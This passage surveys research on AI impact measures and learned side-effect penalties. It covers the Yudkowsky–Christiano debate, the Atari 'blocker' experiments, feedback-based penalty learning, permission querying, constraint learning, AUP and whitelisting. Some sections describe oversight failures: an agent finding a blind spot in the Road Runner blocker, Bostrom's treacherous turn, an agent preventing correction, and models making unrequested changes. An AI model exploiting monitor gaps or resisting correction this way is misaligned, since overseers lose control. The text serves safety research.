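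An agent could save a person's attention by predicting most of their answers instead of asking for them. Christiano had made a similar proposal a few months earlier, arguing that an agent which simulated most of its questions to a person would fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if an agent that really asked would also have failed. Yudkowsky (2015) accepted this only "so long as nothing goes wrong". If the agent simulates the first 99 questions and really asks only the hundredth, the person may answer it differently than they would have after answering the others, because they lack the background that the simulation assumed.

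### A simple core worth understanding

Yudkowsky had another reason for studying low impact directly, which applies even if the agent learns its measure. If low impact has a core that people can understand, they will have a better idea of what a trained AI has learned. Otherwise, they would train an AI to flag possibly dangerous plans without knowing what rule it had learned from the examples. Yudkowsky compared such a rule to a neural network that the right pattern of static can fool, and he worried that it would fail in some odd case the next time the AI gained new options. The AI's planner would tend to find such cases because it would search for ways to avoid a "dangerous" label.

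If designers understand a measure, they can find some of its faults without running an agent. The formula for relative reachability, for example, implies that breaking the last of ten vases adds almost nothing to the penalty, so they can correct this fault in advance. A neural network that predicts objections might have the same fault, but designers would probably discover it only if they happened to test a room full of broken vases. Alex Turner, who led the work on AUP, similarly wanted designers to be able to know, before they switch an agent on, the most impact that its measure would allow.

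But Yudkowsky's argument was conditional on a simple core existing, and Krakovna's doubts about value-independent measures suggest that there may not be one.

Christiano later raised a different doubt. *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes him as unsure that bad outcomes involve more objective impact than the outcomes people want. He expected the default bad future to be one in which increasingly powerful AI makes the world change faster and faster. But people also want AI to help them improve institutions and design and enforce agreements about dangerous technology, which would also change the world a lot. If good and bad futures involve similar amounts of change, even a perfect understanding of "big" would offer little protection. The dominance argument would also be weaker, because an agent that knows only which changes are big would have little idea which ones to ask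 about.

The same post points out that a measure protects people only while everyone uses it. If many developers can build powerful AI and nobody can align it, the protection ends when one of them sets the penalty too low or removes it. This applies to both learned and hand-written measures.

### Whether training would produce the cautious strategy

Christiano offered two explanations of what Yudkowsky might be worried about. One was that a learned measure would break down in radically different contexts, while people might be able to specify a measure that works in them.

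The hand-written proposals give this only limited support. A fixed formula can give completely different results in a new context, as with the count of affected objects that reaches its maximum once an agent understands physics. Arbital describes another impact penalty, written on a whiteboard as a fraction. In some imaginable universes the denominator came very close to zero, which made the penalty enormous. An agent using this formula would have devoted all its effort to reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties. If it began to consider such remote possibilities only after becoming very intelligent, earlier tests would have missed the problem.

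Christiano's other explanation was that a predictor might not use the cautious strategy of treating every big change as suspect, even if it could learn to. It might instead adopt a strategy that scores better in simple environments but generalises worse. This is a central problem for the dominance argument, because training is not guaranteed to find a good strategy just because one exists.

For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 big changes are important, and the designers score a predictor by squared error. For each change, they take the difference between the predicted chance that it is important and the truth (1 if it is, 0 if not) and square it. They then add up the squares, and a lower total is better.

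| Predictions | Squared error | Changes it asks about | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every change | 9.90 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% for eight important changes it recognises, 0% for the rest | 2.08 | 8 | 2,008 |
| 90% for the same eight, 0.2% for the rest | 2.08 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Perhaps the eight changes all involve breaking glass, which is easy to learn to recognise. A predictor that recognises them and ignores everything else has a much lower error than one that gives every change a 1% chance of being important. But an agent using it never asks about the other two important changes, so the total cost is twice as high. With the predictor in the last row, which gives the remaining changes a realistic chance, the agent asks about them all. That predictor's squared error is lower by only 0.004, which disappears when the figures are rounded, so training would barely favour it over the predictor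 that ignores those changes.

Designers could switch to a logarithmic score, which gives an unlimited penalty for a 0% prediction of something that then happens. That would discourage the 0% predictions, but only for kinds of important change that appear in the training examples.

Yudkowsky instead traced the disagreement to how much programmers need to understand what they build. He worried that training on labelled data would not generalise well for tasks that look like prediction in principle, and he called safety systems that nobody fully understands "nigh-inevitable recipes for disaster". In a later critique of Christiano's broader plans, he added that designers can't assume a system will robustly have a property just because they trained it with a score that targets that property.

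Christiano was thinking mainly of the move from a weak agent that proposes dumb plans to a smarter one that proposes cleverer plans, perhaps chosen because they look low-impact. He agreed that even people who want an agent to learn its measure should think about which measure it might learn and how that measure will generalise. He thought he and Yudkowsky might not disagree about what the final agent would look like, and might only be emphasising different parts of the work.

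### Whether experiments could settle it

Christiano thought it was an empirical question which of these problems would be hard to solve by learning. Yudkowsky (2016) worried that the question might not be answered before the stakes became extreme. If simple systems learned a bad concept, Christiano might say that greater predictive power would fix it, and if they learned the concept perfectly, Yudkowsky might say that the test problems were just like the training problems. Neither result would show what happens when the agent becomes far more capable.

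Researchers can at least test smaller shifts, as Turner and his colleagues did when they gave SafeLife agents unfamiliar levels. Weak results like theirs can show that a method generalises poorly, but good results would be less informative, because the agents in such a test are no better at finding loopholes than they were in training.

Yudkowsky said he was not against trying both approaches in parallel, and some of the research he proposed would be useful for either. One idea was to have an AI learn concepts with narrow boundaries. Suppose a learner is told that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" fits, but so does the narrower "all odd numbers between 3 and 19". A learner that favours the narrower rule will exclude 21 without being told to. An agent that learned impact this way would treat as suspect any change unlike those people had already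 approved. The same approach to planning would favour familiar methods, so an AI asked for a burrito would cook one rather than build it with nanotechnology.

Christiano replied that such an agent would be at a significant disadvantage to less conservative ones, and he thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much of this kind of caution designers could leave to the learner. Narrow concepts would also give the checkers more work, because they would have to answer a question about every unfamiliar but harmless change.

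Taylor (2016), in a research agenda co-written with Yudkowsky, asked how to train systems to detect when their training data don't determine the right answer, and to notify people. An objection predictor would need to distinguish cases where people probably wouldn't mind from cases where its training data don't show whether they would. Only the second kind needs a person's attention, so this might shorten the queue if the system could make the distinction reliably.

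### A safeguard that shares the fault it guards against

Turner once argued for a hand-written measure on different grounds. One of his requirements was that an impact measure be value-agnostic, meaning that an agent could compute it without knowing what people care about. For example, he preferred measuring the share of states an agent can still reach to using a neural network that compares two states and outputs how much "bad change" has occurred. His reason was that impact measures are useful mainly if attempts to teach an AI human values fail, and a measure that relies on learned values may fail along with those attempts.

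Suppose the task reward is dangerously wrong in 10% of situations and the impact measure fails in 10%. If the failures are independent, they coincide in 1% of situations. If both depend on the same faulty model of human values, they could coincide every time, and the measure would then offer no protection.

Turner added that a fully reliable measure of bad change would be as hard to build as an aligned AI. If the measure also accounted for which changes were good, an agent that minimised it would already do what people wanted, and designers would not need a separate safeguard.

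However, an objection predictor can be useful without being that good. It only has to flag when a person might object, not rank all possible futures, and the person can then correct it. Designers could also train it on different data from the task reward, so that the two would be less likely to share mistakes. Writing the measure by hand doesn't guarantee independence from the reward either. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example, designers who forgot toxicity when writing the penalty may well have forgotten it when writing the reward.

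Rohin Shah, whose view Krakovna cited, doubted that any measure could be objective, safe and useful at once. He pointed out that people could have valued human superiority at games so highly that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, would have been a catastrophe. A measure that included no information about human values would assign AlphaGo the same impact in that world as in the real one. Turner replied that a low-impact agent could beat people at games while preserving their abilities.

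The two also disagreed about whether AUP met the requirement. Turner described it as value-agnostic by design but moderately aware of human values in practice, because people are more likely to switch off an agent if they dislike what it is doing, which changes what the agent can attain and so raises its penalty. Shah answered that the more AUP relied on people's approval, the less value-agnostic it was, and the more Turner's warning about learned values applied to it. Turner later stopped endorsing his list of requirements as a way to grade impact measures, but the point about shared failures doesn't depend on the list.

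### What language models know about human values

In 2016 no AI could discuss an unfamiliar plan and explain why people might dislike it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and some researchers took its abilities as evidence against the older worries. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett reported that the model could also reason about the ethics of very strange hypothetical cases that were almost certainly not in its training data. He argued elsewhere that people could ask a future model of this kind whether an outcome was good or bad and use its answers as an adequate stand-in for human values. On his reading, a central reason people had expected this to be hard was the complexity of human values.

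This bears on the problem of limited attention. Yudkowsky had expected an AI to lack the knowledge to separate disasters from false alarms. A language model can recognise that an heirloom matters more to most people than a heap of cardboard, so it could probably move many of the important changes towards the top of the list. But Barnett was describing his own conversations with GPT-4, and answering a curious user's question is an easier test than judging a plan that another system has selected because it passes the model's check.

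A common reply to Barnett was that the difficulty had always been getting an AI to care about human values, not getting it to understand them. This matters less for an objection predictor, which only has to give accurate answers because its designers decide what to do with them. It doesn't have to care about the vase, as long as it reports honestly and a planner can't find descriptions that mislead it. An agent with no separate predictor has to act on what it knows, and knowing that people would object to a change does not by itself stop it from making one.

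Barnett answered that language models do act on it, since they both understand and carry out their users' intended instructions. In his account, critics then replied that they had always expected good behaviour from an AI too weak to seize power. They cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had predicted that AI would become easier to direct until a "treacherous turn", when it was strong enough to stop cooperating. If the critics are right, the obedience of today's models is weak evidence of how a much more powerful one would behave.

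Newer models still make changes that people did not ask for, as they did in the 2026 office tests. The rate of such changes is not enough to tell whether the models misjudged what their users would accept or judged it correctly and made the changes anyway.

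## Measures learned from human judgements

To build an objection predictor, designers collect examples of changes, ask people which ones they object to, and fit a model to the answers. They then decide what the agent should do with the model's predictions. Christiano argued that such a predictor should do at least as well as a taught measure of size, but that assumes labelling and training go well. The closest experiments, published between 2017 and 2022, used video games and grid worlds and show several ways the process can go wrong.

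### Building and using an objection predictor

For the box-carrying robot, designers might cut recorded crossings of the room into short clips, each showing the room just before and just after the robot acted. People watch the clips and mark the changes they would object to. The designers train a neural network to predict the marks and hold back some clips to check its accuracy. Given a new clip, the network estimates the probability that someone would object. If the robot can forecast the result of an action, the network can score the forecast before the robot acts.

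The training examples must include the information that people's objections depend on. On AXRP, Krakovna recalled Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if the water is ordinary, but they may care a lot if it is special in some way. A network given only video can't distinguish the two cases, however many clips people label.

Designers can use the prediction as a penalty, as a veto or as a reason to ask a person, and the choice matters most when the prediction is uncertain. Suppose the robot could save time by pushing aside an object under a cloth. The network wasn't trained on covered objects and predicts 0.3. If the designers subtract 5 times the prediction from the reward, the robot loses 1.5 points for pushing the object, so it will push it whenever the shortcut is worth more than that, even though the object might be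 irreplaceable.

With a veto, the robot may not take any action whose score exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would let it push the object, while a threshold of 0.1 would block the push and many harmless actions that the network is also unsure about. If the robot asks a person instead, it gets a definite answer and the designers get a new label, but someone has to be available. Lindner and colleagues similarly suggested using a high impact penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback. They thought this could help most when an action would increase the task reward but also incur the penalty.

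All three uses fail if the network is confidently wrong. If it returns 0.01 for a change that people would hate, the penalty is negligible, the veto doesn't apply and the robot doesn't ask.

### A blocker for Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested a learned veto. A person watched an agent learn an Atari game and could block any action before it took effect. When the person blocked an action, the game received a safe one instead and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the blocker, trained on the person's decisions, took over for the rest of the agent's training. Its inputs were the screen image and the agent's proposed action.

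The blocker used a threshold that the researchers could start very low and raise until the agent could learn the game. The blocker therefore tended to block when it was unsure. This made false alarms more common, but the agent only lost a move with each one.

The researchers chose an outcome in each Atari game to stand in for a real catastrophe. An agent with no oversight caused more than 10,000 of these catastrophes in every game.

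| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the agent's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

The agents in Pong and Space Invaders also learned to play well. Road Runner was harder because its catastrophes were more varied and the agent could gain by causing them. If the character dies at the right moment on the first level, the agent repeats part of that level, where it scores more than it would on the unfamiliar second level.

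An early version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The scene looked different there than at other positions, which is presumably why the blocker didn't stop it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames among the 20,000 used for training and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

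Yudkowsky had worried that a powerful planner would search for cases that a learned concept misclassified. The Road Runner agent tried actions at random, without planning or a model of the blocker, and the game rewarded the deaths that the blocker failed to prevent.

### A penalty compared with a veto

Saunders and colleagues also tested using the labels only to penalise the agent. After the same period of human blocking, the agent received a large negative reward for each catastrophe, but nothing blocked its actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games.

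In Pong, the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier learning as it learns from new experience. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it rarely saw what happened there, and its estimate of the danger drifted. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers froze the network and made the agent always choose its top-rated action, it stopped attempting catastrophes.

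Unlike a penalty applied only during training, a veto that stays in place doesn't depend on the agent retaining what it learned. This advantage lasts only as long as the blocker recognises what the agent is about to do.

### What the blocker learned and what it cost

The blocker's learned measure estimated whether Saunders or Sastry, who watched the agent, would have stopped a particular action on a particular screen. In Pong, they also tested the blocker on agents that had played no part in producing the labels, including agents with a different learning algorithm and one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and it stopped every catastrophe.

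That is good evidence that a learned veto can work for more than one agent, although the concept was very simple. The forbidden zone was always the same strip of the screen. Each game had its own blocker, so the experiments did not test whether what a blocker learned in one game would help in another.

The researchers gave a formula for the amount of human labour:

time needed = time per label × frames watched per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

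In Pong, labelling a frame took 0.8 seconds, one frame in 166 showed an attempted catastrophe, and the blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts, which comes to about 4.4 hours of labelling. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. Starting with an agent that made attempts this rarely, collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of labelling.

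In Space Invaders, the agent similarly stayed to the left of the left-hand barrier after the person had blocked it from shooting that barrier a few times, so it stopped producing examples involving the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with ledges spread over many rooms, they estimated that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

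Designers can therefore collect labels much faster from a clumsy agent than from a careful one. But a predictor trained on a clumsy agent's mistakes may not recognise the more elaborate harm a capable agent could do. Saunders and colleagues suggested asking people to explain why an action was catastrophic, which would provide more information per label. They also suggested letting the person take breaks and return when the agent approached an unfamiliar situation. The system that decides when to call the person back would then have to recognise every new kind of danger.

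### What different kinds of feedback teach

The people in the Atari experiments gave only one kind of feedback. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) compares several kinds for learning a penalty on side effects that are undesirable but not disastrous. In one grid world, a robot pushed a box to a goal and dirtied any rug it pushed the box across. In another, a car splashed water when it drove through a puddle at high speed, and splashing was worse if a pedestrian was nearby. Severe side effects had a penalty of 10 and mild ones a penalty of 5.

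The agent began with no knowledge of these penalties. It collected feedback from an oracle that stood in for a person and fitted a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. For the box-pushing robot, the model's features were whether the robot was pushing the box and what kind of surface it was on. For driving, they were the car's speed and whether a puddle or a pedestrian was nearby.

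| Feedback | What the agent learned from it | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties for random situations | How bad each action was | Little, but people can rarely give such exact numbers |
| Strict approval of random actions | Which actions had any side effect | The difference between mild and severe |
| Lenient approval of random actions | Which actions had severe side effects | All mild side effects |
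| Corrections while the agent worked | An acceptable action wherever the person stepped in | Other acceptable actions, which it assumed were bad |
| Demonstrations of the whole task | Where its own plan differed from the person's | Situations absent from the demonstrations, and severity |

Corrections required few examples because each one showed the agent an acceptable action. Exact penalties and strict approval greatly reduced side effects after 500 queries. Lenient approval was less effective because the agent received no information about mild side effects. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more did not always help.

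The ranking changed when every route to the goal caused some side effect. Strict approval then did worse, because the agent learned that every route was bad but not which was least bad. Demonstrations did about as well as the other methods. Yes-or-no labels may therefore be enough only for an agent that can avoid all objectionable changes.

In Saisubramanian and colleagues' method, the agent first works out how well it can do the task, then looks for the plan with the fewest side effects among those that are nearly as good. The designers set how much worse than the best plan it can be, an allowance called the slack. If the robot needs 10 minutes to push the box over the rug and 11 to go around it, a slack of one minute is enough to save the rug. Because the method doesn't multiply the penalty by λ and subtract it from the task reward, no one has to decide how many minutes a clean rug is worth.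 In the tests, a slack of 15% or less was usually enough to avoid all side effects.

For comparison, the researchers subtracted a weighted penalty from the reward, using a model of side effects learned from exact penalties. This method performed poorly no matter how much feedback the model had received. With a perfect model, it did much better and sometimes came close to the best possible result. Slack has a drawback too, since the agent will use all of it even for a tiny reduction in side effects.

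### Features missing from the model

The learned penalties failed when the agent's description of the world left out something relevant. In one test, the researchers removed the type of surface from the features, since the robot didn't need it to deliver the box. The remaining features recorded only whether the robot was pushing the box, and the feedback appeared contradictory because pushing was sometimes fine and sometimes not.

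Suppose a third of the labelled pushes crossed the rug and had a penalty of 10, while the rest had no penalty. The model would learn to predict a penalty of about 3.3 for every push. Going around the rug takes more pushes than crossing it, so the model would predict a higher total penalty for going around. More labels of the same kind would not correct this.

The penalties did carry over to new layouts. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) trained the driving penalty on one grid and tested it on five others with the start, goal, puddles and pedestrians in different places. Side effects fell considerably. But the new grids had the same eight possible combinations of speed (two options), puddle (present or absent) and pedestrian (present or absent). The test therefore involved new states, but not new tasks or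 new kinds of side effect.

Learning can't help when every available plan is bad, for instance if a rug covers the whole floor. For such cases, Saisubramanian and colleagues proposed that a person change the surroundings by taking up the rug or moving a table. The person only needs to see a few examples of the agent's plans, and the agent doesn't have to learn anything about rugs.

### Asking which features may change

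A more cautious approach is to forbid every change that no one has explicitly allowed. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It treats the last group as forbidden until the user says otherwise.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a carpet and dirties it, while the others require opening a door and sometimes moving a box that may contain something fragile. Asking about every object would be tedious for the user, so the robot first works out which ones matter. It doesn't ask about a box if no good plan would move it, whatever the user said about the other objects.

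The robot then chooses its question by minimax regret. For each set of objects it could ask about, it finds the user preferences under which a different question would have led to the biggest improvement. It picks the set for which that biggest improvement is smallest. The researchers tested this on 1,500 random arrangements of ten carpets in a small grid, where the robot could ask one question about a limited number of carpets. It always found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, with much less computation.

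This version assumed that the robot already had one safe route and was looking for a better one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) dropped that assumption in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. Their robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, it tells the user that it can't do the task safely.

The order of the questions affects how many the robot needs to ask. Suppose, to adapt one of their examples, that every route crosses the same rug, after which the robot must either open a door or move a box. It assigns a 50% chance to the user allowing it to dirty the rug, and 60% each to the user allowing it to open the door and to move the box. If it asks about the door or the box first, because the user is more likely to say yes, it will need 2.24 questions on average. If it asks about the rug first,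 it will need only 1.7, because a refusal rules out every route.

The robot acquires a list of permissions. Unlike the Atari blocker, it can't guess wrong about unfamiliar objects, because it doesn't guess, but it also learns nothing general. Zhang and colleagues assumed that permission for one feature gives no information about another, so a robot that may dirty one carpet has to ask about the next. Their tests used varied layouts but didn't measure transfer, because the robot began each layout without any answers from the others. They suggested asking about only one box if all boxes are guaranteed to have the same status. Without that guarantee, applying the answer to other boxes would again mean predicting objections.

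The safety guarantee also covers only the features on the list. The robot has to know in advance which features exist and how each of its actions affects them. If the cat is not on the list, the robot may let it out without asking.

### Whether a separate measure is easier to inspect

All these methods rely on people's judgements, so designers could ask why they should learn a measure of side effects instead of learning everything people want. Krakovna raised this as an open question in talk slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), asking whether measuring side effects was actually useful or whether an agent could just learn to avoid them with a person in the loop.

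Krakovna gave a tentative answer on AXRP two years later. People's preferences could enter an impact measure through the way it describes the world, through the weights it gives to different options, or both. The result would be a distinct part of the reward function meant to keep the agent's impact low. She thought this might make the reward easier to interpret than one general function learned from preferences, though she said she was not very certain.

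She herself also described the objection that if the measure has to include human preferences, designers must learn those preferences anyway, which is not necessarily easier than learning human values in general. This argument and Turner's similar point about measures of bad change have less force against a predictor that only has to flag possible objections.

The experiments give Krakovna's argument some support. The Atari blocker was separate from the agent, so the researchers could test it with an agent that sought out catastrophes. This would have been much harder if the caution had been part of the agent's own policy. Saisubramanian and colleagues kept their penalty separate partly so that learning about side effects could not corrupt what the agent already knew about its task. They also expected this to make the trade-off between doing the task and avoiding side effects easier for users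 to understand and control.

But a separate measure can still be hard to interpret. Anyone could check the driving penalty by listing its predictions for all eight combinations of features. The Atari blocker was just as separate, yet the researchers found the gap in the top corner of Road Runner only after the agent had exploited it, when they watched videos of it dying there. A measure that covers everything people might object to in a real house would have far more than eight cases. Designers would know which part of the system to examine, but they might not be able to tell what it had learned.

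### Learned intervention since then

*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends these methods to side effects that arise from the interaction of several agents. A predictor that judges each agent separately could miss these, since each agent's action may be harmless by itself. The paper's agents learned from models of human feedback and, in two simulated settings, caused fewer side effects by coordinating than with methods that lacked coordination.

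Robotics researchers have also used the timing of human interventions in other ways. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one earlier method that treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, and another that decides when to intervene based on how novel and risky the situation is. In most of these systems, a person still has to watch the robot, decide when to take over and supply the correction.

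*UniIntervene++* gives most of that work to a second agent, which decides when to take over, what to do instead and when to return control, with a person available as backup. The Atari blocker stopped learning once it had taken over from its human overseer, but this agent keeps learning alongside the robot. That could help it keep up as the robot's behaviour changes, which the first Road Runner blocker failed to do. However, people in this field intervene when a robot is making no progress as well as when it is doing something unsafe, so a model trained on their interventions may learn to predict task failure more than objections to side effects.

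Designers of agents built on language models no longer have to start from a few thousand labelled frames, because the model has already learned a great deal about what people mind. Some designers train the agent itself to confirm irreversible actions instead of using a separate predictor, as in the work of Kovalenko and Redchych. They then have no separate blocker to test against an agent trying to get past it.

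## Measures learned from the environment and from other tasks

People's labels are slow to collect, as the Atari experiments showed, and cover only the changes that someone has looked at. Researchers have therefore searched for unlabelled evidence about side effects. An agent might find it in how people carry out other tasks, examples of ordinary changes, how people have arranged a room, or the usual order of events.

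### One rule for many tasks

Amodei and colleagues suggested learning one penalty and reusing it across tasks, because side effects may be more similar across tasks than goals are. They thought this might hold even for tasks as different as painting walls and controlling factory machinery. They also thought that a penalty known to be safe on one task might be easier to show safe on others. They did not specify what training data would show which changes were bad.

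The closest tests of this idea use demonstrations. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) set out to find a constraint, a rule about what is forbidden, that people obey in every task. If a person who wants a short route takes a longer one, every shorter route must break some rule. Suppose the straight path across a room covers squares A, B and C, and the person walks around them. At least one of the three must be off limits. If the person walks through A and C on other errands, the forbidden square must be B, where the vase stands.

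This reasoning depends on knowing what the person was trying to minimise. If the person took the long way round to look out of the window, the method could wrongly infer that something on the straight path was forbidden, unless the designers had allowed for that much inefficiency. Chou and colleagues chose a strict constraint over a penalty. They argued that with a penalty, it is unclear whether a person made a particular movement to avoid the penalty or to do the task better, which makes it hard to apply the lesson to a task with a different goal.

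*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to methods that can use neural networks. Its example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. The algorithm proposes a constraint and trains one policy per task to maximise reward while obeying it. It then looks for behaviour in these policies that the experts avoided, revises the constraint to forbid that behaviour, and trains the policies again.

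A constraint learned from demonstrations of only one task tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. An expert who only makes toast never opens the dishwasher, so the algorithm may learn that opening the dishwasher is dangerous. Adding demonstrations of washing up corrects this, because the constraint has to permit what the experts did in every task.

In simulated control tasks, the method recovered the true constraint in some cases where the researchers restricted the form it could take. With neural networks, it could still match the experts' safety and task performance. But an agent can match the experts without finding their constraint. Kim and colleagues noted that if two constraints differ only in situations the experts never visit, the demonstrations can't show which is correct. They proved that demonstrations can determine the constraint uniquely, but their condition requires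 as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and the constraint must have reduced each expert's reward. A room with 100 squares and five possible actions would need 500 distinct expert policies.

Their tasks also shared the same environment, physics and constraint. The experiments therefore support reusing a rule for a new task in the same environment, but they do not test the larger step that Amodei and colleagues had in mind, from a painting robot to a factory.

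### When the real objective arrives late

An agent may also have to act before it knows what the later tasks are. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, modelled this as a game between an agent and a person, in which only the person knows the true reward function. The agent starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and learns nothing more about the true one until the person reveals it in full at a random time.

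They proved that the best policy before the reveal balances the reward the agent expects now against its ability to pursue whichever objective it later receives. If the chance of a reveal is the same number p at every step, the agent should act as though each state s had this reward:

R′(s) = (1 − p) × average reward of s + p × average of the best total reward attainable from s

Both averages are over the possible true reward functions, and the agent discounts later rewards more steeply when p is higher. Suppose a room with a whole vase has an average reward of 1 and an average attainable total of 9. Breaking the vase changes these to 1.2 and 6, because it opens a shortcut but puts some later objectives out of reach. If p is 0.1, the room is worth 1.80 per step with the vase whole and 1.68 with it broken, so the agent should spare the vase. If p is 0.01, the agent expects to wait longer for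 its real instructions and has less reason to keep its options open. The room is then worth 1.08 per step with the vase whole and 1.25 with it broken, so the agent should break it.

Turner and colleagues used this model to assess attainable utility preservation (AUP), the hand-written penalty on changes in what an agent could achieve. They ran an AUP agent and a standard agent in two small grid worlds, revealed an objective after ten steps, and scored each agent by adding the reward it earned before the reveal to the most it could earn afterwards. Neither agent had seen the objectives used for scoring.

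In the world where a box can get stuck in a corner, AUP did better than the standard agent on 78% of 1,000 random objectives. In a world where the agent can bump into a pacing person, it did better on only 49%, and the researchers did not know why. When the objective penalised the side effect, AUP scored 472 and 495 points higher. When the researchers reversed that objective to reward the side effect, AUP scored only 2 and 20 points lower, having stayed able to do well under either objective.

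The model assumes that the agent cannot influence when the reveal comes. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that a real agent might prevent people from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective. They also described the distribution over possible objectives, which someone has to supply, as hard to specify. If no objective in that distribution involves the vase, the agent loses nothing by breaking it.

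### Whitelisting ordinary changes

In 2018, before he developed AUP, Alex Turner proposed whitelisting, in which an agent learns which changes to objects are acceptable and is penalised for all others. The agent divides what it observes into objects and assigns probabilities to what each one might be. Designers build the whitelist by showing the agent examples of acceptable changes, such as a closed door becoming an open one.

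Suppose the agent is 90% sure that an object is a vase and 10% sure that it is a heap of shards. After a collision, the figures are 10% and 90%. The agent has moved 0.8 of its belief from "vase" to "shards", and because that change is not on the list of allowed changes, it receives a penalty proportional to 0.8. Designers can allow shards to become a vase without allowing the reverse, so the agent can repair things without penalty. A measure of the distance between two states would penalise the repair as much as the breakage.

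Turner also sketched a version without fixed categories. A neural network represents each object as a point in a space where similar objects lie close together. To judge a change, the agent finds the approved change with the closest start and end points, and the penalty grows with the distance between the two changes. An agent that had seen people open cupboards might then be willing to open an oven. This ability to generalise is the whitelist's biggest difference from the robot of Zhang and colleagues, which has to ask about each carpet separately.

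Turner tested the basic version in 100 random grid worlds of up to five by five squares, where an agent had to reach a goal quickly and got no explicit penalty for breaking things. A standard agent broke more than 80 objects. With moderate noise in object recognition, the whitelisting agent finished every level and broke none. At the highest noise settings, it failed up to ten levels. The test simulated object recognition, so it gives little evidence of how well the method would work with a real camera.

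If a harmless effect is missing from the whitelist, the agent usually misses an opportunity but does no damage, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden effects can let it do harm. But this holds only if harm shows up as a change in what some object is. Turner pointed out that passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive would incur no penalty, because the drive still looks like a drive. An agent could also make a change so slowly that it mistook each step for noise in its observations.

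A whitelist can also stop working if the agent changes how it divides the world into objects. Suppose the whitelist does not allow a floor to become loose tiles. If the agent comes to regard the floor as a collection of tiles, pulling them up no longer turns one kind of object into another, so the same whitelist no longer protects the floor.

Turner's agent is also penalised for changes that other people cause, so it might stop someone from breaking a plate they meant to throw away, or put objects into protected storage before it starts work. The hand-written penalties had the same problem when they used the starting state as their baseline.

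### What an intact vase reveals

If a vase is still intact in a room where people often walk, those people have probably taken care to avoid it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) bases an algorithm on this observation. In its example, a robot arrives in a room that a person named Alice has been using, and she tells it to go to the purple door but doesn't mention the vase on the way. The robot tries to infer what Alice must have wanted for the room to look as it does.

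Suppose the robot begins with a 50% chance that Alice cares about the vase. She never breaks it if she cares, but breaks it on 30% of her trips across the room if she doesn't. If the vase is unbroken after one trip, the chance that she cares rises to 59%. After ten trips, it is 97%, because someone who didn't care would have had less than a 3% chance of leaving the vase unbroken. A carpet gives no evidence, since it looks the same whether or not Alice minds people walking on it.

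The full algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, considers every sequence of actions that could have produced the present state. It assumes that Alice usually chose actions that served her preferences, and adjusts its estimate of those preferences to make that state as likely as possible. The robot then acts on a weighted sum of the inferred preferences and the task reward.

Shah and colleagues compared it with a penalty for any change from the starting state and with relative reachability, which counts the states an agent can still reach.

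| Grid world | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase on the robot's direct route | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase |
| A toy train moving around a track | Breaks the train to stop it moving | Avoids the train | Avoids the train |
| A train that needs a battery, which the task reward omits | Does not supply one | Does not supply one | Supplies one |
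| Apple trees and a basket, with no task reward | Does nothing useful | Does nothing useful | Picks apples |
| A vase that Alice had no reason to pass | Avoids the vase | Avoids the vase | Breaks the vase |

The battery world shows what this method adds to a general penalty for change. Using up a battery is irreversible, so both penalties discouraged it. The inferring robot concluded from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wanted the train to run. It also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries, because the evidence fit both explanations.

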